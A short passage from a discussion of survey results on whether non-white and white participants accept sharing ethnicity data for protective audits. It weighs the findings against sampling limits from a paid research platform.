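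Non-white participants were more willing than white participants to accept basic protection, with scores of 80 and 74. This is some evidence against the assumption that minorities will be more likely to refuse, at least for audits. It is weaker evidence about live decisions, where an honest answer can lose someone a job or a loan and the harm can differ by group. The survey also recruited people from a paid research platform, and nearly all of them had told the researchers their ethnicity, so the people most likely to refuse were probably missing from the sample.
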